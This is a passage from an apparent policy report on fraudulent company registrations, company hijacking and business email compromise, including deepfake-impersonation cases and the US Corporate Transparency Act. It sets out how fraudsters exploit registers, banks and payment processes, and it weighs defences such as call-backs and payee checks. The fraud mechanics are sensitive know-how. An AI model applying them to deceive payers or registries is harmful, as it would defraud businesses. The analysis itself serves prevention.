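The discount probably made the Northglenn filings much more attractive, since few people would spend almost $800,000 registering companies at one house. But bulk registration continued after the fee returned to $50. Yufeng Services LLC began operating on 1 April 2026 and formed more than 6,400 companies in about three and a half months, sometimes 300 in a day. Dozens of people have complained that it used their home addresses without permission, according to Westword. Colorado's Attorney General would not say whether his office was investigating.

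More is known about how fraudsters used the Denver companies than about how they used the Northglenn ones. In May 2026 the Attorney General, Phil Weiser, sued over more than 12,000 entities allegedly registered to virtual mailboxes, which receive post on a customer's behalf. Many allegedly posed as universities or as brands such as Nike and Estée Lauder. His office has linked earlier false filings to cryptocurrency, investment, romance and online shopping scams. It alleges that fraudsters use a company's good standing to win victims' trust, and sometimes to open bank accounts.

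Unlike the Larkfield hijacking, these schemes don't need an old company. A lender might care that a company is 12 years old, but a shopper who looks up an online store may be satisfied that it is registered with the state. A company formed last week would pass that check, and the fraudster can abandon it after the first complaints.

Colorado had already tightened its rules. Since July 2025, an individual who serves as a company's registered agent must have a valid Colorado ID or otherwise prove residency. But the agent can also be another company, and the online form only asked the filer to tick a box stating that this company had agreed. One firm told Westword that strangers had twice named it as their agent without permission. In one case, the new company replaced the firm with itself five hours later, too quickly for the firm to notice.

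A law that took effect on 12 August 2026 bans the use of fraudulent entities as agents and makes it easier to flag and dissolve them. The law will help once someone has established that an entity is fraudulent. Yufeng was still in good standing on 13 July, and so was a company registered to the home of a Monte Vista man who had complained to the state. Asking the named agent to accept each appointment from its own account would help earlier, and would take honest agents one extra click.

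### Scripts, filing services and AI agents

Nobody has shown that generative AI played a part in any of these bulk registrations. Beall and Westword do not mention it in their accounts of the Colorado cases, nor does Companies House in its account of the three UK firms that helped to register more than 11,000 companies.

Filing at this volume doesn't require generative AI either. Spread over a year, 15,830 filings come to about 43 a day, which one person could type in a little over two hours at three minutes a form. Yufeng's busiest days are harder to explain that way, because 300 filings in eight hours leaves 96 seconds for each. A small team could manage that pace, but so could an ordinary script that copies rows from a spreadsheet into a web form.

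Many of Yufeng's companies have names made of random letters, and none that the newspaper checked had a website. This suggests the filer did not use generative AI, which could easily have supplied thousands of plausible names and descriptions. The filer may not have bothered with plausible names because the register accepted "YRTYTDKUFYGS LLC".

AI agents can fill in web forms, but a script does the same repetitive job more cheaply and with fewer mistakes. Agents would be more useful for work that differs from one company to the next, such as building each company's website or answering letters from the state. If a registration office starts rejecting meaningless names, filers may use agents to invent plausible ones, and the office would lose an easy sign of bulk filing.

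Accountants and formation agents have long submitted large numbers of documents lawfully, often with software, and some honest founders will ask an AI agent to fill in the form. Speed or automation is therefore not proof of fraud. The office needs to know who is responsible for a filing more than whether software typed it. Since January 2026, Indiana has required third-party filers to identify the people they file for and to give this information to the state on request. The UK's planned registration of filing agents has a similar aim.

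### Powers in five states

A ministerial filing office that spots a suspicious document may still have to accept it. Several states have changed this, and the NASS report summarizes their different approaches.

| State | Before or shortly after filing | After a complaint or other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Checks the residency of individual registered agents; asks for photo ID for older revivals | The Secretary of State forwards likely violations to the Attorney General. If the company ignores the notice or a judge finds a violation, the office marks the record, redacts misused names and addresses, and blocks further filings |
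| Connecticut | May check the data, the filer's identity and the company's authorisation, and reject what it cannot authenticate | May dissolve a company if it cannot verify its data |
| Indiana | Staff review most filings; the office can refuse invalid main addresses, such as a parcel shop | Sends written questions, and may remove filings or dissolve the company if nobody replies |
| Iowa | May require delivery by post or in person if it has credible information about fraud | Removes misused names and addresses after a review; may dissolve a company that ignores written questions |
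| Mississippi | May refuse a document within 10 days of its submission | Treats a filing as fraudulent if the filer doesn't respond within 30 days |

Connecticut has the broadest power to act early. Its law lets the office confirm that the company itself authorised a filing, the check that failed at Companies House. The law does not require this check for every document, so its value depends on how often staff use it.

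Colorado's procedure gives an accused company more protection, but it involves two offices and can be slow. According to Beall, 948 of the state's fraud complaints were waiting for the Attorney General on 3 July 2024, almost half of those received since February 2023. Only 704 were finished. The August 2026 law may speed up the procedure.

Mississippi sets firm deadlines for disputing a filing. The owner files a notarised declaration, and the office notifies the person who made the disputed filing. If that person replies, the office makes a preliminary decision and allows 10 more days for an answer. A hijacker who keeps replying could hold on to the record for well over a month. The office's power to refuse a document within 10 days is more useful against hijacking, if the owner hears about the change in time. An alert on the first day gives Reyes nine days to object, but a letter from a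 debt collector will come too late.

The remedies also differ in what they leave on the record. A Mississippi order treats the false filing as though it had never existed, which may help an owner who is disputing a debt. Colorado leaves a visible warning that strangers misused the company's record. Ohio restores the earlier information and keeps the false document out of public view. A lender would learn more from Colorado's warning, but Larkfield might prefer Ohio's clean record when it applies for credit.

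Indiana, Iowa, Colorado and Mississippi all treat a company's failure to answer a notice as a reason to act. This works well against someone with 6,400 disposable companies, who is unlikely to read the post for each of them. Generative AI could weaken this check by writing a different, plausible reply to every notice, though no state has reported this so far. An office can prepare by asking for things that are harder to fake than a letter, such as confirmation from the building's owner or a reply to a code posted to the address.

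Complaints about individual companies can also miss the person behind them. Colorado's Secretary of State told Westword that the office had received no complaints about Yufeng, because the man in Monte Vista had complained about the company registered at his house. In another Colorado case, the Attorney General alleges that an LLC registered 370 companies to one home in Cripple Creek. At 10 minutes per complaint, the homeowner would need about 62 hours to report each company separately. The Secretary of State's office already knows which companies share an agent, account or payment card, so it could review them all after the first complaint.

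### Fees, address checks and limits on bulk filing

A higher fee discourages people who need thousands of companies and expect to earn little from each. It does much less to deter a fraudster who expects one large payment. The average business email compromise reported to the FBI in 2025 cost about $123,000, enough to register 2,460 companies in Colorado. Fees have no effect on someone paying with stolen cards, which is one reason Indiana and Mississippi review filings after a payment dispute.

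Honest founders pay the same fee as fraudsters. The UK register gained 815,280 companies in the year to March 2026, so every extra £10 on the fee would cost founders about £8 million a year. Colorado's experience suggests that the fee shouldn't be close to zero, but it doesn't support raising it much further.

Address checks vary more in quality. Connecticut can require every address to be valid according to the postal service, which would catch an invented street but would not have caught the Northglenn filings, because the house was real. Colorado and New Hampshire restrict registered agents' use of mailbox services. These rules deny fraudsters some addresses, but they also affect people who run a business from home and don't want to publish where they live. Indiana responded by creating a separate contact address for certain virtual businesses.

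The man in Monte Vista learned of the company at his address only because advertisers wrote to congratulate him. A state could notify residents itself by mailing a code to the address and waiting for the filer to enter it before registering the company. A stranger would then need access to the mailbox of every house he used, and residents would learn about the misuse before the company existed. This check would delay honest founders by several days, and a fraudster with a virtual mailbox would still pass. The state could spare most founders the delay by mailing codes only when an address, agent or account has already appeared in several recent filings.

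Limits on volume are the most direct answer to bulk registration. With a limit of 10 companies a day per account, Yufeng's 6,400 would have taken 640 days instead of about 100. But with 30 accounts it would have taken about three weeks, so the office would have to apply the limit across linked accounts, agents and cards. A limit on each address would have stopped the Northglenn filings on the first day, but not someone who spread them over thousands of homes.

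Large formation agents would exceed any such limit. The office could exempt agents that have verified their identity and agreed to keep records of their clients, so a one-time check would replace repeated delays. An exemption is risky if the office doesn't supervise the agents afterwards, because the three UK firms behind the 11,000 companies were a filing service.

### Holding and reviewing suspicious filings

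A hold works better against hijacking. The office would keep a change of president or address off the public record for a few days and notify the existing officers using the contact details it already had. If Reyes confirmed the change, it could take effect at once. If she objected, it would stay off the record, so the lender would never see it.

A hold would hurt honest filers whose old contacts don't work or won't cooperate. For example, a family may need to replace a director who has died, or a board may have dismissed a president who still controls the company's email account. A hold should expire after a set period or go to a person who can examine the evidence, because otherwise one angry ex-director could freeze the record.

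Human review can catch things that a fixed rule would miss, and Indiana's staff already look at most filings. The UK register is much larger than Indiana's. Companies House accepted 16.5 million filings in the year to March 2026, and spending two minutes on each would take 550,000 hours, the work of more than 300 full-time staff. Companies House has instead introduced automated monitoring and tried AI tools that look for suspicious activity. It stopped 26,797 suspicious filings that year, up from 10,588 the year before. The rise could mean better detection, more fraud or both.

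These figures also suggest where software would be most useful. Companies House has published no error rates for its tools, so this example assumes that a tool catches 80% of suspicious filings and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It also uses the stopped filings as a rough count of all suspicious filings, although some may have been honest and other suspicious ones certainly got through.

| | New companies | Filings for existing companies |
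|---|---|---|
| Accepted in the year | 815,280 | About 15.7 million |
| Stopped as suspicious | 9,556 | 17,241 |
| Suspicious filings the tool would flag | 7,645 | 13,793 |
| Honest filings the tool would flag | 8,153 | About 157,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 48% | 8% |

Spending five minutes on every flag would take about 15,500 hours, a year's work for nine or ten people. The main burden would fall on the 165,000 honest filers who had to wait. An office could cut that number by reviewing only the changes a hijacker needs, such as a new director, address or email. It could cut the number further by flagging unusual combinations, such as a new user account replacing every director of an old company in one day.

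A broad rule can still be sensible for a short time. In March 2026, Companies House found that people in one community in Northern Ireland had accepted money on social media for their personal details, which others then used to form fraudulent companies. It flagged every application from the area for extra checks, and reported that this stopped further suspicious companies from reaching the register. Honest founders faced the same checks, so an office that uses a rule like this needs a quick way to clear them, such as a passport chip reading or a call from staff, and a date for reviewing whether the rule is still necessary.

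## Opening accounts for companies and acting on their payment instructions

A fraudster who has registered a false company, or altered the record of a real one, usually needs a bank account to collect any money, and must pass the bank's know-your-business (KYB) check to open one. Somebody then has to pay into the account. In business email compromise (BEC), the payer is often a genuine company authorised to make the payment, and the fraudster has misled one of its employees about where to send it.

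### From the application to the account

Suppose Anna Reyes applies for an account for Larkfield Pumps, Inc. The bank needs to establish whether the company exists, who owns it, whether Reyes may act for it, and whether it does the business she describes. The business register is less useful for each successive question.

| Step | What the register can supply | What the bank must find elsewhere |
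|---|---|---|
| The company exists | Name, number, formation date, current status | Tax number, trading address |
| Who owns it | In the UK, people with significant control (PSCs); in most US states, nothing about shareholders | A declaration from the company, share records, identity checks on the owners |
| The applicant may act for it | Directors or officers, where the state publishes them | Bylaws, a board resolution, confirmation from another director |
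| The business is real | Age and filing history; in the UK, accounts | Premises, customers, tax returns, incoming payments |

A register search can show that a company called Larkfield Pumps, Inc. is in good standing, but not that it is the firm its customers know by that name. Filing offices generally refuse a name that is already on their own register, but they don't usually check registers in other states or countries, so two companies can both be called Larkfield Pumps. The bank should record the register number as well as the name, and check that the address, website and tax number belong to the company with that register number.

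US banks get the least help checking who owns a company. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted American companies from reporting their beneficial owners to the federal government, so a bank has no official list to compare with Reyes's answer. It can check that the owners she names are real people, but it may not discover an owner she leaves out.

The last step, testing whether the business is real, is the most useful against a company that exists only on paper. A court document published by the US Department of Justice describes sham companies that a defendant and his helpers registered with the State of Georgia to open business accounts for receiving stolen money. The companies had no premises, earned no legitimate income and paid no wages. Generative AI can create a website, a business plan and invoices to invented customers for such a company, but it can't give it a warehouse or several years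 of tax payments.

An honest company formed last month may not have these either, so a bank that insisted on them would turn away most new businesses. The bank can instead ask what payments the company expects and compare them with what arrives. If a new pump distributor predicts $20,000 a month and receives $1.9 million in its third week, the bank has a good reason to hold the money while it asks questions.

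### Legal duties in the US, UK and EU

All three systems follow the international standard described earlier, but they differ in how much a bank must check for itself.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners to identify | Anyone with 25% or more, plus one person who controls the company | Anyone with more than 25%, or who controls the company in another way | Generally anyone with more than 25%, or who controls the company in another way |
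| Source for the owners | The customer's own statement, unless the bank has reason to doubt it | The bank may not rely on the register alone | The bank may not rely on the register alone |
| Proof of registration | One of several documents the bank may use | Required before the relationship starts | Required when the relationship starts |
| Differences from the register | No general duty to report them | The bank must report material ones to Companies House | The bank must report them |
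| Applicant's authority | Largely left to each bank's procedures | The bank must verify it, and the applicant's identity | The bank must verify it, and the applicant's identity |

In February 2026, FinCEN stopped requiring US banks to identify a company's owners again each time an existing company customer opens another account. A bank must still check again if it learns something that casts doubt on the information it has.

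As of late 2026, EU countries still apply national laws based on a common directive. On 10 July 2027, a single regulation will replace most of these laws and lower the ownership threshold to exactly 25%. The AMLA draft on people who act for a company is part of the detailed rules under that regulation.

British banks can now see from Companies House data whether a director has verified their identity, but this doesn't replace the bank's own check. Banks also have a duty to report differences between the register and what they learn about a customer, which can improve the register. If Reyes tells the bank that she owns Larkfield and the register names someone else, the bank should report this to Companies House.

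### A company with the supplier's name

Business email compromise (BEC) often begins with a real debt. Suppose a water utility owes Larkfield $180,000 for pumps. A fraudster who has read the correspondence, or only seen the contract announced, poses as Larkfield and asks the utility to pay into a new account. The pumps have arrived and the amount is correct, so the only false payment detail is the account.

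A company that looks like the supplier makes this detail more believable. Its account is in the expected name, its invoices match the account, and anyone who searches the register will find it listed.

The best-documented example predates generative AI. According to the US Department of Justice's *Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison*, Evaldas Rimasauskas registered a company in Latvia with the same name as an Asian computer hardware manufacturer and opened accounts for his company at banks in Latvia and Cyprus. Two large US internet companies that regularly did multimillion-dollar business with the real manufacturer then received emails that appeared to come from its staff, with instructions to send the money they owed it to those accounts. Between 2013 and 2015, the two companies sent Rimasauskas more than $120 million. BTPM (2019) identifies them as Google and Facebook, and the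 manufacturer as Quanta Computer of Taiwan.

Rimasauskas also arranged for banks to receive forged invoices, contracts and letters explaining the large transfers. These documents appeared to be signed by the victims' executives and bore false company stamps. A bank that asked about a transfer could have received papers that matched the account name. He pleaded guilty, and in December 2019 a New York judge sentenced him to five years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $49.7 million and repay $26.5 million.

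According to LSM's *Lithuanian accused of stealing 100m through Latvian company*, the Latvian records placed Quanta Computer Inc. SIA (SIA is the Latvian form of limited company) in an apartment building in Daugavpils. That is an odd address for a manufacturer selling equipment worth millions, though plenty of honest small firms have one like it. Google or Facebook could have found the address by looking up the company that owned the new account, instead of checking that a company called Quanta existed.

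Other groups have used simpler versions. The US Department of Justice's *Massive International Fraud and Money Laundering Conspiracy* describes an indictment of two men who allegedly supplied bank accounts to fraudsters around the world. When a fraud required an account in a particular company's name, they arranged for money mules (people who receive stolen money and pass it on) to open one. Members of the group routinely filed statements that they were trading under that name and showed these statements to banks. Filing such a statement doesn't create a company, so it is an even cheaper way to get an official document with the right name on it.

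Fraudsters can use shell companies with unrelated names for a similar purpose later in a scheme. The US Department of Justice's *Transnational Email Fraud Scheme Nets Prison Terms* describes a case in which one defendant set up shell companies and opened accounts under fictitious identities to launder the money. The leader of the US operation was sentenced to 17 years in prison.

A hijacked company would be better cover than any of these. If a hijacker opened an account in Larkfield's exact legal name, Larkfield's customers would see the correct name and register number and a long filing history. None of these four prosecutions describes a hijacking, so this risk is an inference from how the checks work.

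Many business email compromise (BEC) frauds don't involve a lookalike company. In a case reported in ENR's *Scammer who posed as contractors sentenced to seven years in prison*, a fraudster registered a web address almost identical to that of Rodgers Builders, a contractor working for Appalachian State University. An email from that address, using a real Rodgers employee's name, asked the university to update the firm's bank details. A few days later the university sent $1.9 million to the fraudster's account.

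### What AI adds

AI helps a fraudster more with talking to employees than with opening the account. Chatbots can write polite, accurate emails in any language and keep up a correspondence for weeks. Voice cloning can imitate a particular person on the phone, and a live face swap can do the same on video. Employees used to have good reason to treat a call from the boss as confirmation of an odd email, but that is no longer safe.

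In the most famous case, in early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British design and engineering firm, joined a video call with people who looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024) quotes a police officer who said that everyone else on the call was an impersonation. The fraudsters had found video and audio of the real people on YouTube. According to Fortune (2024), the employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside and sent $25.6 million in 15 transfers. He discovered the fraud after checking with the company.

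A smaller case in Singapore in March 2025 followed the same pattern but added a fake lawyer. The Singapore Police Force's *Singapore and Hong Kong Police Force recover over $670000 in a scam* (2025) describes a Zoom call with an imitation of the victim's chief executive, followed by messages from the supposed lawyer. On 26 March the victim sent more than US$499,000 from the company's HSBC account to another company's account in Singapore, which the fraudsters controlled. Most of the money then went to Hong Kong. The next day the fraudsters asked for another US$1.4 million, and the victim became suspicious and alerted HSBC. The police recovered more than S$670,000, roughly the whole first payment.

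The receiving account belonged to a company, so a bank had accepted that company as a customer. The police did not say in their statement how the company passed the bank's checks, or whether its directors were real.

In November 2026 prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men over a much larger scheme. The US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the losses at about $129 million. (Super intelligence is the department's term for AI here.) The men were arrested in Spain and the UK and have not been convicted. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) sets out the alleged method:

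- An employee, often in accounts, received an email that appeared to come from the chief executive and asked for help with a confidential transaction.
- The fraudsters arranged a phone or video call in which AI imitated the executive's voice, and sometimes their face.
- The false executive told the employee to contact a lawyer at a major firm, whom another member of the group was ready to play.
- The "lawyer" gave the instructions to wire the money.

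The indictment alleges that the group targeted thousands of companies. *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI* (Greig, 2026) lists six losses, from $2.6 million at a Rhode Island bank to $11.5 million at a British technology company. Together they come to about $32 million, a quarter of the total.

This one alleged scheme suggests that the FBI's 2025 count of AI-related BEC, only about $30 million, misses a good deal. If the $129 million was spread evenly over the period in the indictment, the scheme's share for 2025 alone would exceed the FBI's total. However, some victims were outside the United States and may never have reported to the FBI.

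The whole sum should not be attributed to AI, though, since Rimasauskas took a similar amount from two companies with emails and forged papers. The false lawyer may also have needed little technology, because an employee who had never met the real lawyer could not compare the voices. AI was most useful for imitating the one person whose voice the employee knew.

Senior people can be deceived too. In *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in September that Fideuram, the private bank of the Intesa Sanpaolo group, had lost nearly €100 million after its chairman wrongly believed he was talking to a lawyer.

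### Which defences would have worked

Companies have four common defences against these frauds: calling back on a number already on file, requiring two people to approve a payment, matching the payee's name to the account, and delaying payment when bank details change. The table applies the first three to the cases above. Its entries are judgements based on published accounts, since nobody tested the defences in these cases.

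| Case | Call back to a number on file | Second approver | Payee-name check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quanta lookalike | Very likely to stop it | Only if the approver contacted Quanta | Would probably show a match |
| Appalachian State University | Very likely | Only if the approver contacted the builder | Depends on the name on the account, which the report doesn't give |
| Arup | Very likely | Possibly | No help if the fraudsters gave the account's real name |
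| Singapore company | Very likely | Possibly | No help if the fraudsters gave the account's real name |

Calling back works well because the employee chooses the number. A fraudster with a perfect copy of the chief executive's voice still can't answer the chief executive's phone unless he has also taken over the line. The call has to go to a number the company held before the request arrived. A fraudster may send a harmless-looking email updating a supplier's phone number a month before asking to change the bank details, so a new phone number needs the same check. A number found on the register or on a website is less reliable, because a hijacker could have altered the register and anyone can build a website.

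The victims in the New York case spoke to someone besides the false chief executive, but the false executive had introduced that person. Heaton (2026), in *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer*, suggests finding the law firm's number independently and ringing its switchboard. Heaton runs a business that sells this kind of advice, but the advice is sound and costs almost nothing to follow.

Two-person approval works when the second approver was not involved in the original request and is expected to question it. It adds little if both people read the same email. Heaton cites a report that the alleged fraudsters' handwritten script for the "lawyer" was designed to keep victims from discussing the calls with colleagues, which suggests they worried about a second person's questions. A company can counter this with a written rule that even confidential payments need a second approver, since a real chief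 executive can always tell one more person.

Delaying a payment helps only if someone notices or checks for fraud in the meantime. In Singapore, a one-day hold would have kept the money in the account until the second request made the victim suspicious. Appalachian State University paid within days of the change. It could have written to the builder's old email address and waited for a reply before paying.

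Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026) found that stronger controls appear to have slowed some payments, but it found limited evidence of material wider harm to consumers or businesses. The evaluation covers banks' fraud controls in general, so it can't show how well holds work on payments to a supplier whose account details have changed.

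The receiving bank is sometimes best placed to spot a fraudulent payment. The FBI describes a city government in Oregon that wired more than $6 million to a fraudster in April 2025. A month earlier, the FBI had asked for a freeze on the same account because of another victim, so the receiving bank queried the payment, and the city's bank was able to recall it.

### Payee-name checks in the UK and the EU

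Under Britain's Confirmation of Payee service, the payer's bank sends the payee's name and account details to the receiving bank, which replies that they match, nearly match or don't match. The payer can ignore a warning and pay anyway. The service covers more than 99% of transactions on the two main British transfer systems, according to FF News' *Anti-Fraud Tool Confirmation of Payee Expanded to Hundreds of More Firms*. Regulation Tomorrow's *PSR publishes consultation on Specific Direction 17* (2026) explains that its main purpose was to stop misdirected payments, though it was also expected to reduce fraud somewhat. In July 2026 the Payment Systems Regulator proposed removing the expiry date of 1 November 2026 from the order that requires the check. The regulator fined Bank of Ireland UK in February 2026 for introducing the check late, according to its *Fraud victims get £243 million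 back*.

A name check should catch a fraudster who claims to be Larkfield but gives an account in the name of J. Smith. It can't catch an account opened by a lookalike company, and it doesn't help when the payee is new. In a chief-executive fraud, for example, the employee doesn't know who should receive the money, so the fraudster can give the true name of the account.

Its effect on losses is hard to isolate. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* reports that losses from authorised push payment fraud, in which the victim is tricked into sending the money, are about £73 million a year lower, and that there were nearly 35,000 fewer scams. But it attributes both falls to the rule that makes banks reimburse victims, which protects consumers, very small businesses and charities. The falls work out to roughly £2,000 a scam, far less than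 a typical diverted business payment.

Later figures from UK Finance, the banking trade body, cited by Heaton, are less encouraging. Losses to this type of fraud rose 22% to £316 million in the first half of 2026. Invoice and mandate fraud, where someone persuades the victim that a payee's bank details have changed, accounted for £18.7 million, three-quarters of it from business accounts. Losses to chief-executive fraud more than doubled to £3.3 million, with the highest average loss per case of any type. These frauds happened while name checks covered nearly every transfer, though nobody knows how many other frauds the checks prevented.

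Since 9 October 2025, EU rules have required banks in the euro area to offer a free check of the payee's name before a customer authorises a euro transfer. A bank that fails to provide the check can be liable for a misdirected payment. Business customers may opt out when they submit many payments in one batch. This is convenient for a large payroll, but it also removes the check from supplier payments, and much of the damage from business email compromise (BEC) involves such payments. Official EU fraud statistics appear about a year late, and the figures for 2025 will cover less than three months of the new system.

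American companies have less protection. Under the commercial code that US states have adopted, a bank receiving a wire can generally credit it by account number alone, unless it knows that the name and number belong to different people. A fraudster may therefore not need an account in a matching name.

### When a call pays for itself

A call-back is worth making if the loss it is likely to prevent is larger than its cost. The average BEC complaint to the FBI in 2025 involved a loss of about $123,000. If a call costs $20 in staff time, the break-even point is:

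$123,000 ÷ $20 = 6,150

The company therefore saves money by calling if more than about one request in 6,150 is fraudulent. This estimate favors calling because it assumes that the call always exposes the fraud, that the company would otherwise lose the average amount, and that it would recover none of it.

| Assumption changed | Break-even point |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 6,150 |
| The call exposes only half of the frauds | 1 in 3,075 |
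| The company would have recovered 58% of the money anyway | 1 in 2,583 |
| The call costs $100, for instance because the supplier is abroad | 1 in 1,230 |
| All three of these together | 1 in 258 |

In 2025, the FBI's recovery team dealt with 3,900 incidents and froze 58% of the attempted thefts, a total of $679 million. That rate is probably too high for an ordinary victim, because the team can act only when someone reports the theft quickly. The average loss may also overstate what a small company would lose, because a few very large thefts raise it.

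The share of requests to change bank details that are fraudulent has not been published, so a company has to use its own records. A company that receives 200 such requests a year would spend $4,000 a year on calls to check them. At the first break-even point, it would receive one fraudulent request about every 31 years, which helps to explain why staff stop calling even where the calls are worth making.

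It makes more sense to call about new payees, changed details and unusual instructions from a senior colleague than about every invoice. A company that pays 10,000 invoices a year would spend $200,000 calling about all of them, which is more than the average loss, and most of those payments go to accounts it has used for years.

A company can reasonably skip the call for a small, single payment to a new payee. For a $500 payment, the call breaks even only if at least 1 in 25 such payments is fraudulent. Skipping it is a mistake when a supplier's stored bank details change, because a fraudster can change them when a $500 invoice is due and then receive the payment for a later $180,000 one.

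## Deciding how much a register should verify

When a registrar leaves something unchecked, every bank, supplier and customer who relies on the entry has to check it or accept the risk. A single check at the register would save them work, but it would burden everyone who forms a company, and most of them are honest. Most US states accept any filing that meets the formal requirements, the United Kingdom verifies the identities of the people behind the company, and Germany has a notary and a court examine each company before it is registered.

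### Colorado, the United Kingdom and Germany

Forming an LLC in Colorado takes an online form and $50, and the state doesn't generally verify the owners. New York charges $200 to file a new LLC, according to Northwest Registered Agent's *The New York LLC Transparency Act Guide*.

The United Kingdom checks who the directors are before the company can exist, but not whether the business is real.

Germany has the most thorough process. To form a GmbH, the usual kind of limited company, the founders sign its articles before a notary, a lawyer who holds a public office to authenticate legal documents. The notary checks the founders' identity, explains what they are agreeing to and sends the application to the local court that keeps the commercial register. The court examines the application and can refuse it. Since August 2022 founders have also been able to complete the notary's part of the process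 online. Software reads the chips in their identity documents, and the notary compares the stored photographs with the people on a video call.

| | Colorado | United Kingdom | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before registration | Formal requirements; residency of an individual registered agent | Identity of the directors | Identity and documents, by a notary and then a court |
| Cost to the founder | $50 | £100, with a free government identity check | Usually several hundred euros in fees, plus at least €12,500 of capital for a standard GmbH |
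| Speed | Fast enough for one firm to form 300 companies in a day | Usually about a day once the directors have codes | Often several weeks |
| Known abuse | 15,830 LLCs registered to one home | More than 11,000 companies formed with help from three unsupervised firms; paid front directors | Paid fronts who take over failing companies |

A founder has to provide the capital, but it stays in the company and is not a fee. Germany also has a version of the GmbH that can start with €1 of capital.

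The abuse in the German column is known as *Firmenbestattung*, or "company burial". The owners of an insolvent company transfer it to a front, who moves its office and is then hard for creditors to find. This can happen even when a notary has identified the front correctly, so fronts are a problem in the strictest of the three systems too.

Notaries give more protection against hijacking. In Germany, a notary must certify the signature on an application to register a new managing director. A stranger trying to take over Larkfield Pumps would therefore have to identify himself to a notary and produce a shareholders' resolution appointing him, instead of just filling in a web form. He could still forge the resolution, with or without AI, and the notary can judge who is signing more easily than whether the absent shareholders voted.

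The three countries don't count fraudulent companies in a comparable way, so nobody can say how much fraud the extra checking prevents. Its cost is easier to estimate. If each of the 815,280 companies that joined the UK register in the year to March 2026 had paid £500 for a notary, founders would have spent about £408 million. That is a lot to pay for a check that a front person can pass. A registrar could instead require notaries only for changes of control, where they help most.

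### The Corporate Transparency Act

The United States tried to collect ownership data without changing how its states register companies. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in January 2021, required companies to report their owners to FinCEN instead of to the state.

*Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (Sauer, McArthur and colleagues, 2026), the government's filing in a Supreme Court case about the Act, sets out what Congress required. A company had to name anyone who owned at least 25% of it or exercised substantial control over it, along with the person who filed its formation papers. It had to give each person's birth date, address and the number of a driving licence or similar document, and report any changes. The database was confidential, and Treasury could share its contents only in specified circumstances.

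The database would not have been a verified register. According to Business Law Today's *What Fresh Hell Can This Be?*, companies also had to send an image of each person's identity document. But the system had no face check, so a company could have submitted a fake image from a site like OnlyFake. The Act's strength was that it gave investigators a name to start from and made a deliberate lie an offence in itself.

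According to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, the reporting rule took effect on 1 January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies. Courts blocked it nationwide at times in late 2024 and early 2025. On 2 March 2025 Treasury said it would stop enforcing the Act against US citizens and domestic companies, and on 26 March FinCEN exempted them. About 20,000 companies formed abroad and registered in a US state still had to report.

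Reinvent Albany's *Confirmation Hochul Veto Has Wrecked Key NYS Anti-Money-Laundering Law* (2026) attributes a lower number, 11,667, to FinCEN, but with either number the exemption covers more than 99.9% of the original companies.

FinCEN made the exemption permanent in a rule that took effect on 14 August 2026. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) presents it as relief for millions of law-abiding business owners that doesn't compromise national security. FinCEN also said it would delete the information US persons had already reported. Foreign companies must still report their foreign owners, but not their American ones.

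### Two sets of lawsuits

Opponents of the Act had meanwhile sued to overturn it, and a federal judge in Alabama ruled that Congress had no power to pass it. In December 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision. It held that Congress could regulate anonymous companies because together they have a substantial effect on interstate commerce. It also found that the reports were limited enough to comply with the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches.

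More than two dozen Republican attorneys general asked the Supreme Court to take up the question, arguing that the power to regulate companies belongs to the states, according to Bloomberg Law's *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review* (2026). The Court declined to hear two challenges in October 2026, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*, so the Act survives and a later Treasury could restore the reporting duty. That probably explains why opponents kept fighting a law that no longer affected most of them. They have also turned to Congress, where a House committee scheduled a repeal bill for consideration in 2026, according to Leddy, in *Group Urges Supreme Court to Hear Corporate Transparency Act Case*.

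In the other lawsuit, filed in Oregon on 27 October 2026, 20 states and the District of Columbia challenged the exemption and sought to overturn both the 2025 and 2026 rules. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration’s Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats* (2026) argues that the exemption makes the Act nearly useless and hampers state investigators who trace money.

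The case depends on how broadly Treasury can use its power to make exceptions. The Act lets Treasury exempt "any entity or class of entities", with the agreement of the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security, if requiring them to report would not serve the public interest and would not be "highly useful" in fighting financial crime. Treasury found that domestic companies met both conditions. The states argue that exempting almost everyone rewrites the law.

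The broad wording helps Treasury, but Treasury's finding is harder to reconcile with the purpose of the Act. The government's own Supreme Court brief quotes a congressional report that describes secrecy about owners as a "primary obstacle" to tackling financial crime. If that is right, it is hard to see how the owners' names would not be highly useful.

The exemption stands for now. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* notes that the states have asked the court to halt the deletion of existing data, and that it is unclear whether FinCEN has already started deleting it. The deletion is the most urgent part of the case because a court that reinstates the rule may not be able to recover the data.

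### New York and other state substitutes

A state could collect the data itself. New York passed its LLC Transparency Act in December 2023, but the act relied on federal law to define "reporting company" and "beneficial owner". When FinCEN exempted domestic companies, New York's law no longer covered them either. Legislators passed a bill to write the definitions into state law, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on 19 December 2025.

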